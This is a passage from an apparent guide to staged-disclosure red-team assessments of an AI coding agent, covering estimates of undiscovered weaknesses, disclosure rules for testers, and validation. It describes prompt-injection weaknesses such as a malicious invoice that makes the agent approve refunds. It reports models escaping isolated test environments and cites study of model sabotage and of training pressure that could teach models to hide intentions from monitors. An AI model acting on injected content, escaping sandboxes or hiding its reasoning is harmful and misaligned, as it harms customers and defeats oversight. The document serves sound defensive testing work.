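They recommended a model that lets defects differ in how easy they are to find, combined with an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of defects found and adds a fraction of the number that only one inspector found. The fraction is a half with two inspectors and three quarters with four. In the example with 100 weaknesses, two searches would give a jackknife estimate of 52, no better than before. Four searches with the same probabilities would give 72, which is much closer but still too low.

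Petersson, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research* (2004). They found that most evaluations recommended the same jackknife model, but that few people had reported using the method in practice.

These results are discouraging because a staged-disclosure assessment usually has only two lists. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) is more encouraging. It simulated code inspections and found that a model allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than a policy of never inspecting again. An estimate too rough to publish as a count can still help someone decide whether to pay for another week of testing. But real inspectors may not behave as the simulation assumed.

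The method probably works less well for security testing than for inspection. Inspectors all read the same document from beginning to end, and the document has a limited number of faults. The coding agent's testers choose where to look, and they may disagree about how many weaknesses a family of prompt injections contains.

### How often do independent finders collide?

Security researchers have studied the related question of how likely it is that a vulnerability found by one person will also be found by someone else. Governments care about the answer because an intelligence agency that keeps a vulnerability secret leaves the public exposed to anyone else who discovers it.

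*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one independent finder. For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris assembled more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from large software projects, including Chrome and Android. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities, most of which were unknown to the software's makers.

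| Study | What counts as a collision | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | A Microsoft bulletin credits more than one independent finder | About 8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Another party independently finds the same vulnerability within a year | 15% to 20% |
| Ablon and Bogart | An outsider publicly discloses a vulnerability from the private collection within a year | About 5.7% |

The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. A bulletin credits only people who reported the vulnerability in time and wanted credit, so Ozment's figure probably leaves out some finders. Ablon and Bogart could see public disclosures but not other people's secret collections, and professional exploit developers have reason to keep vulnerabilities they expect to stay secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates in projects that many people were examining at the same time.

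None of these figures is a benchmark for the coding agent's 37.5%. Spread evenly over the year, 5.7% would be about 0.2% in two weeks. But that is the chance that someone happens to find and publish a particular vulnerability, whereas the company paid a team to spend two weeks on one product.

A low collision rate could mean that software contains an enormous number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, or only that researchers divided the work, with some examining browsers and others examining phones. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would give a high estimate in both cases.

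### Duplicate reports from AI tools

All three studies predate AI tools that can find vulnerabilities, and in 2026 open-source maintainers began to describe a different pattern. In *Significant raise of reports*, the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said that most reports were now correct and that, for the first time, the list was receiving daily duplicates, in which two people had found the same bug with similar tools.

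Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that by May Linus Torvalds, the founder of the Linux kernel, was complaining of "enormous duplication". According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI systematically find the same bugs, often on the same day. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, also lists duplicates among his problems in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) and attributes them to people running the same tools.

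The duplicates matter for embargoes, the periods when a finder and the developers keep a vulnerability secret while preparing a fix. Bachmeyer (2026) argued in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers should treat anything a language model has found as already public, because the model would probably give a similar answer to the next person who asked. Lang (2026) supported this in a reply with the same title, citing an observation from the software company Red Hat, where several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue during its embargo. Tarreau, who also maintains the program HAProxy, told other maintainers that they were gradually giving up embargoes for such vulnerabilities, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

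These experienced people are describing the reports they receive, and their accounts agree. But they don't give the share of reports that are duplicates, and they may overestimate it because duplicates waste time and are therefore memorable.

### Echo's three models

The contrary evidence comes from a comparison of three AI models that Echo, a software security vendor, published on 18 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each searched the same three open-source projects once, using Echo's framework for finding vulnerabilities. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

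Echo, as a security firm, has an interest in the conclusion that one model isn't enough. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes its co-founder saying that companies also need to validate findings and continuously deliver fixes across thousands of components. The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them yet, because Echo is withholding the projects' names until their maintainers have been told.

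Two models can miss the same flaw for different reasons. Only Claude Mythos found a flaw that lets a 512-byte input shut down a service. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports Echo researcher Yuval Saggie's explanation that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it but was hunting for another kind of attack. Disagreement about what counts as a flaw also lowers the overlap. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Claude Mythos rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour, not a bug. Echo's automated validation rated it low.

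SRLabs, a second security firm, reports a similar pattern in *Beyond Fable*. Four models together found 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two of those categories appeared in all four models' results. However, one model ran on only one of the two codebases, and SRLabs did not validate the findings in the categories it counted.

Echo's result and the maintainers' complaints can both be true. If a project has 500 equally findable flaws and 100 people each report one at random, any two people have only a 1 in 500 chance of reporting the same flaw, but there are 4,950 pairs of people, so about ten pairs will match. A maintainer sees everyone's reports, while Echo compared only three searches. Those searches also used three different models, whereas many of the people writing to the kernel's list probably used the same model or the same published tool.

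If the company and its testers use the same tool, they will share too many findings and the overlap estimate will be too low. If they use tools with different specialities, they may share too few and the estimate will be too high.

### Estimating from three searches

With three or more searches, assessors can make a more cautious estimate from the number of issues found once (f₁) and the number found twice (f₂). Under a lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao developed in the 1980s, the number still unseen is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). For Echo's counts this is 100² ÷ 40 = 250, and adding the 121 known issues gives a total of about 371.

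That version suits a large number of searches. For three, the result follows from a short calculation. Suppose each search has the same chance p of finding a given issue, while p may differ from issue to issue. The expected number that all three miss is the sum of (1 − p)³ over all issues. The expected number found once is the sum of 3p(1 − p)², and the number found twice is the sum of 3p²(1 − p). A standard result called the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

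(f₁/3)² ≤ f₀ × f₂/3, so f₀ ≥ f₁²/3f₂

where f₀ is the number unseen. For Echo this is 10,000 ÷ 60, or about 167, for a total of about 288.

This method's advantage over Lincoln-Petersen is that it allows issues to differ in difficulty. When they do, the true total is probably higher than the estimate, which is why the estimate is a lower bound. But the method assumes that the three searches are equally good, and Echo's clearly weren't. Claude Mythos had 25 validated findings, GLM-5.3 had nine and GPT-5.6 Sol had eight. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished in about 24 minutes, while the others took around three hours.

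Chao's lower bound can exceed the true total when searchers differ in ability. If one search finds half of 100 equally difficult flaws and another finds a tenth, they find 50 and ten on average, with five in common. That leaves 50 flaws found once (f₁) and five found twice (f₂). The version of Chao's formula for two searches adds f₁²/4f₂, or 125, to the 55 known flaws, for a total of 180. Lincoln-Petersen allows the two searchers to differ in ability and gives 50 × 10 ÷ 5 = 100, the correct total.

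Pooling the three projects adds another error. Six of the seven passes on one library came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while on another, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other models missed. Pooling makes the overlap too small if models specialise in this way, just as steering the testers away from one another would, and too large if one project is easier for every model.

Many of the 121 issues may also not be real. Echo tested only the 55 that the models had rated high or critical, and 13 of those didn't work, according to Smith. If the same proportion of the 100 issues found by only one model were false and all the others were real, the estimate would fall from 288 to about 193. The validation also wasn't independent, because GLM-5.3, one of the three competitors, wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings.

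Each model ran only once per project, so it is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects differences between models and how much is chance. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs combined found substantially more than a single run did. A second run of Claude Mythos on Echo's projects might therefore have disagreed with the first.

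The estimates of 371 and 288 illustrate the arithmetic, but neither is reliable enough to quote as the number of flaws in these three projects. The counts do support the weaker conclusion that another search would probably find something new.

### What can a search that finds nothing show?

The company may have a narrower question, such as whether one customer can make the agent reveal another customer's files. If the team finds no way to do this, the company needs to know how strongly the failed search suggests that no way exists, and an estimate of the total number of weaknesses doesn't help much with that.

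Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate this. Let q₁ be the chance that a search would succeed if the system were unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it would succeed if the system were acceptable. When n independent searches all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Failures are more reassuring when this factor is smaller. A search with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. A search with the same q₁ but q₀ = 0.85 cuts them by only a third, because it usually succeeds against acceptable systems too. Kaur therefore objects to reporting attack success rates alone. When testers must demonstrate a security hole, q₀ should be close to zero because they can't demonstrate one that doesn't exist.

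The other number has to come from what Kaur calls a positive control, a system known to have the problem. Suppose the company creates one by planting a flaw in a copy of the agent that lets users read other customers' files, and an AI tester finds it in six out of ten fresh runs. That suggests a q₁ of about 0.6. If the company had thought there was a 50% chance of the same kind of flaw in the real product, one run that doesn't find it lowers this to 29%, and three independent runs that don't find it lower it to 6%.

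The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on what the tester learned from the last. The outside team's two weeks of testing therefore count as one trial, even if the team sent thousands of prompts. Kaur would accept another run as a new trial if it had a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. That seems too generous when the same AI model does all the runs. The copies share blind spots, so the 6% may be far too low. The calculation is also too optimistic if the planted flaw is easier to find than the real one would be.

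A fixed list of test prompts allows a different calculation, because each prompt can be a separate trial. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful answer, Kaur calculates with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers to prompts like these is below 0.57%. But test authors often write many variations of the same prompt, so their results may not be independent. With ten related prompts per group and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit also doesn't apply to attacks that differ from the tested prompts.

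Kaur also shows that finding no failures isn't always weak evidence. When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, no failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the lower rate than exactly one failure is for either. But the same result is almost no evidence against much rarer harms, because a system with a harm rate of 0.01% would produce no failures in 520 prompts about 95% of the time.

### When is an estimate worth publishing?

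With one register and one outside team, the company should publish the raw counts (24 entries, 15 findings, nine matches) and keep the estimate for its own planning. Readers can then make their own estimate using assumptions they find plausible. Most customers would read "about nine weaknesses remain" as a measurement and wouldn't know that the true number could be two or 37 even if every assumption is right.

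An estimate is worth publishing when the company has at least four separate searches of the same frozen copy, with the same scope and no steering. Four is a rule of thumb, based on the poor results with small groups of inspectors. The searches should use different people or AI models, and there should be enough matches that a few disputed ones don't change the estimate much.

The company can test the method with planted flaws. If it plants 20 and several outside teams search for them, it can estimate the number planted from the overlap in what the teams find, then compare that estimate with 20. An estimate of 12 would be a good reason not to trust the same calculation for the real weaknesses. But the company shouldn't simply scale up the real estimate by the same ratio. Briand and colleagues tried to correct their models with errors from earlier inspections and found limits to this approach,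 both in theory and in the data.

A company that publishes an estimate should also publish its interval, the number of searches, and the result for each reasonable way of counting the disputed matches. If the searches had the same scope and mostly found the same easy weaknesses, the company can call the estimate a probable minimum. If the company sent the testers away from areas it had already searched, it should publish only the counts, because the estimate could be several times too high.

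## Which known weaknesses should testers be told about at once?

The company with the coding agent told the testers about four of its 28 open entries before they started. It should disclose a weakness early when in doubt, because wrongly keeping one secret can hurt someone, whereas the company loses only one data point if the disclosure was needless.

The control team should decide whether to disclose an entry early by asking what harm keeping it secret could do. Severity alone is a poor reason to disclose it. The password leak is among the worst weaknesses in the register, which is why the company wants to know whether outsiders can find it within two weeks. Sealing the entry doesn't delay the repair, because the company's engineers already know about it.

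### Four harms of withholding a weakness

Most obviously, withholding a known weakness can harm testers or outsiders. If an agent sometimes overwrites files outside its project, a tester who doesn't know this may run it on a laptop that also holds another client's data. An image generator can pose a legal danger, since testers who don't know that ordinary requests sometimes produce illegal images could end up possessing them.

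Secrecy can also leave testers working from false assumptions. They may believe that the test environment has no internet connection, or that the logs record every command. If the company knows otherwise and doesn't tell them, they may take risks they would have avoided or draw conclusions from incomplete records.

A third harm arises when somebody makes a decision before the register of known weaknesses is unsealed. On day ten, the company's board asks the testers whether the agent is ready for its first bank customer. The testers truthfully answer that they have found no way for one customer to read another's files, but the sealed register describes one. The board has relied on people who lacked a fact that the company's own security staff had.

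Finally, the company may freeze all repairs so that the testers attack the same product throughout. Here customers bear the risk. Suppose a repair is ready on the first day, and on each day without it there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker exploits the weakness. Over a two-week freeze, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.995¹⁴ ≈ 6.8%

If five such repairs are delayed and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 30%. If an attack would cost customers $2 million, delaying one repair has an expected cost of about $136,000. The testers' 240 hours cost $60,000 at $250 an hour.

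The 0.5% is invented, and few companies could estimate the real figure, but they can work backwards from a risk limit. To keep the added risk from one delayed repair below 1%, the daily chance of an attack must be below about 0.07%, or roughly one attack in four years. It is hard to be that confident about a weakness that a hired team might find within two weeks. The company should therefore release the repair to customers, even if it has no separate copy to freeze for the testers and the measurement is worse as a result.

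### Known defects in the test environment

The company must tell testers at once about any known defect in the test environment. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several evaluations in which models reached real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three such cases, all involving third-party test environments. OpenAI disclosed another from an evaluation with the security company Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one evaluation scenario.

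SC Media's account gives no sign that anyone knew about this misconfiguration before the runs. The July incident involving Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's models got out of an internal test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in a package-registry proxy (a server that passes on requests for software packages). An early-disclosure rule would not have prevented these incidents, because there was no known weakness to disclose. But they show how badly a test can go wrong when its isolation fails. A company that knew of such a gap and withheld it from testers would knowingly expose outsiders to the same danger.

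The duty should apply to the testers too, since they often supply the environment and may have their own list of its known defects. They should share that list with the company before the first run. The two sides can also check before testing that the environment blocks connections to an outside server they control.

The columnist in SC Media wants contracts to go further. An evaluator that found a serious defect in an environment would have to notify every customer whose runs used the affected configuration, even if the defect came to light in someone else's test. The evaluator would therefore keep a dated record of each run, including the environment version, network rules and active safeguards. This is one columnist's proposal, not an industry standard, but the records would be valuable in a staged-disclosure assessment. If someone found a gap in the isolation on day nine, the control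 team could use the records to tell which earlier findings it affected.

### A decision procedure

The control team can put these questions to each entry in turn:

1. Is anyone exploiting the weakness? If so, disclose it and give its repair priority.
2. Could the testers hurt themselves, other people or outside systems because they don't know about it? If so, disclose it, unless the company can remove the danger first.
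3. Would it make the test's results or safety precautions unreliable? If so, disclose it, even if the company thinks it has just repaired it.
4. Will anyone rely on the testers' judgement before the unsealing? If so, postpone the decision or open the register sooner.
5. If every answer is no, seal the entry.

Testers should be told at once about a weakness that is under attack, even if telling them doesn't speed up the repair. The company would learn little by withholding it from them, because an outsider has evidently found it already. Withholding it is also risky, because staff may dismiss a real attack as part of the test, or the testers may overwrite evidence that investigators need.

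The four early-disclosure entries in the example each have at least one of these problems:

| Entry | Why the testers must know | What the company tells them |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious invoice makes the agent approve refunds | An attacker has used it against two customers | The full entry, and how to recognise the real attacker's activity |
| The agent overwrites files outside its project | It could destroy the testers' other work | The full entry, and an instruction to use only disposable machines |
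| The agent's command environment can reach the internet through the package-download service | The agent could reach outside systems, and the promised isolation is false | The full entry, and an order not to start until both sides have checked the repair |
| The logs lose commands when several tasks run at once | Nobody could reconstruct what the agent did | The full entry, and an instruction to run one task at a time |

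The company could have kept the file entry sealed if it routinely gave every tester a disposable machine, which would have removed the danger. It shouldn't rely on an unexplained warning to keep an entry secret, because a good tester who is told to "run only one task at a time" will wonder what happens with two. If the company has to give a specific precaution, it should treat the entry as disclosed and leave it out of the rediscovery rate.

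Removing entries can change what the rate means. The team found nine of the 24 sealed entries, or 38%. If all 28 had been sealed, the rate could have been from 9 of 28 (32%) to 13 of 28 (46%), assuming the rest of the search had gone the same way. A company could also use early disclosure to remove entries that would make it or its testers look bad. The third party that reviews the register before the freeze should therefore check the reasons for each early disclosure, and the company should publish how many entries were disclosed early and how severe they were. If half the register needs early disclosure, a blind segment is probably not worth running.

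### The control team's powers

TIBER-EU is a useful model because its testers attack banks' live systems for months. Its control team can suspend the test if it threatens the bank's data, systems or important services. As a last resort, if the test can't otherwise continue and the responsible authority approves, the team can turn it into a limited purple-teaming exercise, in which the attackers and defenders cooperate.

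The control team for the coding agent needs comparable powers. It should be able to pause the testers, shut down their copy of the agent, open one entry or the whole register, and end a repair freeze. Any one member should be able to order a pause, since a mistaken pause wastes only a few hours, but restarting should require agreement. The head of the outside team also needs the right to stop work without asking the company.

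Unlike in TIBER-EU, no public authority follows a private test of a coding agent. The company's control team may hesitate to open an entry that embarrasses its employer, so the contract can let the third party that holds a copy of the register open entries too.

Nobody should have to invent the reasons for early unsealing during an emergency. The plan could list these in advance:

- Someone starts exploiting a sealed weakness, or publishes enough detail for others to do so. The control team opens that entry the same day.
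- The testers plan an experiment that would trigger a danger described in a sealed entry. The control team reads their plans each morning and opens the entry before they begin.
- A new finding makes a sealed weakness more dangerous. If the testers find a way to write to the log files that the agent obeys, for example, the control team opens the sealed entry about those files.
- The launch date moves forward, or the testers lose so many days that they may not have time for the validation segment. The control team opens the whole register.
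- Evidence emerges that the test environment isn't isolated. The control team stops all testing, tells the testers everything it knows about the defect, and establishes whether outsiders need a warning.

The control team records each early unsealing in the contamination log, and the company reports the rate both ways, as it does for a leak.

Reading plans each morning works for a human team, but 40 copies of an AI agent can run thousands of commands within a few hours, so some triggers have to be automatic for AI testers. For example, the environment could halt every run as soon as it detects traffic to an unapproved address.

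### Should an assessor ever lack a material fact?

Companies also ask assessors for a judgement, such as whether the agent is safe enough to sell to a bank. An assessor who doesn't know the worst weaknesses in the register could easily get this wrong. One can therefore object that a company should never withhold material facts from its assessors, even for two weeks.

Financial auditing supports the objection. It would be strange for auditors to let a company withhold its list of known accounting errors. The international standard ISA 580 requires auditors to ask management for a written statement that it has given them all the relevant information and access they agreed on. If management refuses, the auditors must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

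AI assessors have begun to ask for similar assurances. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results weren't misleading. METR later asked Anthropic to confirm a similar list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had shared all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. This assumption is close to the statement ISA 580 requires, though it covers abilities rather than security holes.

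METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an assessor can do with such information. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR rated the reasoning and the adequacy of the information behind each of Anthropic's main claims. It considered the information sufficient for seven of the nine routes to harm. For the other two, targeted sabotage of safety research and the poisoning of future models' training data, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would have to take. METR called this a significant issue but still agreed that the overall risk was low.

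One of Anthropic's initial answers to the checklist also turned out to be doubtful. The question was whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them, which makes its reasoning less useful to monitors. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

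This supports the objection, because METR needed time as well as access. It began its official review on 20 August and published the result on 28 October. If METR had received the checklist answers on the last afternoon, it couldn't have followed up on the doubtful answer. But the case also shows that early disclosure doesn't guarantee accurate information, since a company can be wrong about its own system. METR therefore asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the company's answers, and sought private interviews with staff who hadn't seen those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

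Brundage and colleagues' recommendations further support the objection. They want auditors of AI companies to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the assurance it is meant to provide. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge, but auditors can't adjust it in response to an entry that is still sealed.

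The usual reply would be that the blindness is temporary, agreed to by the assessor in advance, and over before anyone signs a conclusion. ISA 580 is compatible with this reply, since management must date its written statement as near as practicable to the auditors' report, and not after it, so the auditors need a complete account by the time they sign. An assessor who chooses to search blind is also using the freedom over methods that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but an assessor who accepts a sealed register only because the company insists is not.

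ISA 580 also warns that written statements aren't sufficient evidence by themselves. Opening the register an hour before the assessor signs would satisfy the wording of the reply but defeat its purpose, because the assessor needs enough time to test the entries, ask questions and revise its conclusions.

A larger assessor can avoid most of the conflict by dividing its staff. Anthropic initially shared its draft risk report with only a small team inside METR, which could later share information about it with the rest of METR's core staff. In a staged-disclosure assessment, two staff members could read the register on the first day while the testers search without it. These two readers could check that the company chose the right entries for early disclosure and prepare questions for the validation segment. They would have to stay out of the search, because even praising one result over another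 could reveal an entry. An outside team of three can hardly spare two people for this, but it could hire one independent reader.

### When time runs out

The reply fails if the assessor has to report before the register is unsealed, so the plan should set the unsealing date by counting back from the report's deadline.

Reproducing an ordinary software vulnerability takes an estimated five hours. At that rate, testing all 28 open entries would take 140 hours, or nearly six working days for a team of three. If the team needs two more days for questions and follow-up, the register has to open at least eight working days before the report is due.

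Some real assessments are too short for staged disclosure. The evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 lasted eight days. Three testers would have about six working days in that time, and would need all six to test a register of this size. SecureBio's four working days with Astra would not have been enough even if testers had been given the register at the start. In an assessment that short, the company should hand over the register at the beginning and give up on measuring rediscovery.

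Any delay should shorten the blind segment. If the coding agent is unavailable for four of the first ten working days, the testers get six days of blind searching and the register still opens on schedule. Both sides may be tempted to extend the blind segment instead, the testers because they are still making discoveries and the company because it would postpone outsiders' examination of its worst known weaknesses.

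If the report is due before the register is unsealed, the assessor can describe what it tried and found. It should state that it hasn't seen the register, and decline to say whether the agent is safe. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit assumptions and conditions of validity. One condition could be that nobody may use the blind results to justify a release until the assessor has examined the register.

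The contract has to protect that statement. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public post. Such a review can protect secrets, but a company could also use it to delete the statement that the register stayed closed. Anthropic also reviewed METR's 2025 report before publication, but made no changes. METR describes an informal understanding that the review would catch confidential information, not approve conclusions about risk. A staged-disclosure contract should put that understanding in writing.

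### What the EU and Illinois require

Current rules entitle outside assessors to information but don't specify when they must receive it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments for developers that sign the EU's voluntary code. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. The access signatories give evaluators can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.

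The Code also commits developers to providing "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. They note that the meaning of "sufficient access" remains ambiguous. "Sufficient information" is ambiguous too. A developer that opens its register halfway through an evaluation could plausibly meet the commitment if the evaluators still have time to use it. A developer that never opens it would have a much weaker case, especially if the register contains weaknesses relevant to the risk under study.

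Illinois law is more specific about access. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must get all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the Act. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first US state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

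These audits examine whether a developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, risk assessments and public reports. They don't measure how many weaknesses outsiders can find, so there is little reason to keep the auditor blind. If the auditor needs the register to judge compliance, the developer can't reasonably use another team's blind search as grounds for withholding it. Different people should do the audit and the blind search, even if they work for the same firm. The audit rule may not cover the maker of the coding agent, because it applies only to developers that build very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million.

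A blind segment doesn't suspend legal reporting deadlines either. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a sealed weakness led to such an incident, the developer should tell the testers at least as quickly as it tells the state.

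### Could sharing the register help attackers?

The company may worry that the complete register is too dangerous to give to outsiders. Anyone who stole it would have instructions for 28 working attacks on the product.

In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues used three workshops and expert consultations, involving 39 people in total, to rate the security risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. They rate access to evaluation data and results among the lowest in overall risk, but rate its risk of accidental exposure as high and note that the results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. They describe their ratings as indicative. A detailed register of known weaknesses is probably more dangerous than most evaluation results, because each entry explains how to make an attack work.

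Outside firms sometimes expose material by accident. Hurel and colleagues cite a contractor that left a folder with guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone, although there was no evidence of misuse. Their suggested precautions include environments from which nobody can export files, session logs, passwords that expire automatically, and duties to destroy data and report breaches. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The Illinois law lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking.

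The company should choose restrictions that still let the testers do their work. For the coding agent, the testers could read the register on machines that the company controls and receive the attack script for each entry only when they are ready to test it. The scripts could be written to work only against the test copy. Providing a summary instead of a script would be safer still, but the testers may not be able to reproduce the weakness from it. Banning notes would make it hard for them to compare 28 entries with their own findings.

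Staging slightly reduces the risk of a leak, because fewer people hold the register during the blind segment. But that risk isn't a good reason to keep the register closed to testers permanently. They leave the blind segment with 15 working attacks, six of them new to the company, so the company already has to trust them with dangerous information. If the register leaks to strangers, the company should assume attackers will use every open entry. It should start repairs at once, warn customers about any weaknesses they can protect themselves against, and open the register to the testers that day.

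## How are known weaknesses tested after the list is opened?

When the company opens the register, the outside team has 28 known weaknesses to test: the 24 sealed entries and the four it heard about at the start. It also gets the separate list of weaknesses the company believes it has fixed. Suppose this list has eight entries, including the file deletion.

The team should start with the six high-severity entries it missed, out of eight on the sealed list. The nine entries it rediscovered can wait, because it already has a working attack for each.

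### Reserving the time

Testing the 28 open entries takes 140 hours. Testing the eight claimed fixes adds about 40 hours, or nearly two more days for three testers. Looking for variants and combinations takes more time.

The plan has to reserve the hours for validation in advance because validation comes last, and any earlier delay shortens it. If time runs short, the team can skip the variants of minor entries. The six serious entries it missed need only about 30 hours, so the team rarely has a good reason to leave them out.

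### Reproducing an entry and checking its conditions

A tester follows the entry's instructions on the frozen copy of the agent and checks whether the attack works, so the entry must be detailed enough to follow. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, is a reasonable template. Reports under the policy typically state the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw, and a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out.

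The tester then changes the conditions one at a time. According to the register, the password leak requires a customer to install a package containing a malicious comment. If the attack also works when the customer merely opens the package, it is more dangerous than the entry suggests.

Some weaknesses appear only under test conditions. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users and switched off the system that bans accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that some of the resulting failures would be much harder for real attackers to encounter. If a listed weakness was found in a test like that, the team should retest it with the normal protections on.

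If the attack doesn't work, the company's engineers should try it themselves on the same copy. If they succeed, the entry remains valid but needs better instructions. If they also fail, the team records the entry as not reproduced and leaves it out of the corrected rediscovery rate. In the example, three of the 15 missed entries are left out for this reason.

For the other 12, the team should check its records to see why it missed each one. It may never have opened the affected part of the product, or it may have tried the right attack too few times. It may also have noticed the weakness and dismissed it as harmless, which suggests that it dismissed other things too soon.

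### Rating severity without the company's rating

A tester who sees an entry rated "low" has little reason to spend much time on it. When the company freezes the register, it should therefore put its severity ratings in a separate file with its own hash, and open that file later. The control team knows the ratings, so it can put the serious missed entries in the first batch and mix in a few minor ones to avoid revealing the ratings.

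Testers try each entry and rate it before they see the company's rating. Suppose one entry says the agent reveals the names of files in other customers' projects, and the company gave it a low rating because the files' contents stay hidden. A tester might rate it higher, since a file name can reveal an unannounced merger. If the tester and the company still disagree after discussing it, the final report should give both ratings and the reasons for each.

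### How many attempts are enough?

If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ. With 50 attempts, this is 36%, so a team that stops there will miss the weakness more than a third of the time. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

which means 149 attempts. For small success rates, the answer is close to three divided by the rate.

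| How often the attack works | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Under 0.1% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

In their study of software repairs, Le and colleagues ran each exploit ten times to catch bugs that don't appear on every run. Ten runs is sensible for most program crashes, but it would usually miss an attack that succeeds against a language model 2% of the time.

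The chance of missing at least one weakness also grows with the length of the register. If ten entries each have an attack that works 2% of the time, and the team makes 149 attempts at each, there is about a 40% chance that it misses at least one of them. A script can make these attempts overnight, so the team can make many more for serious entries.

The same arithmetic applies to a fix. If the attack never works in n attempts, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

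(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%. But even at 1%, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

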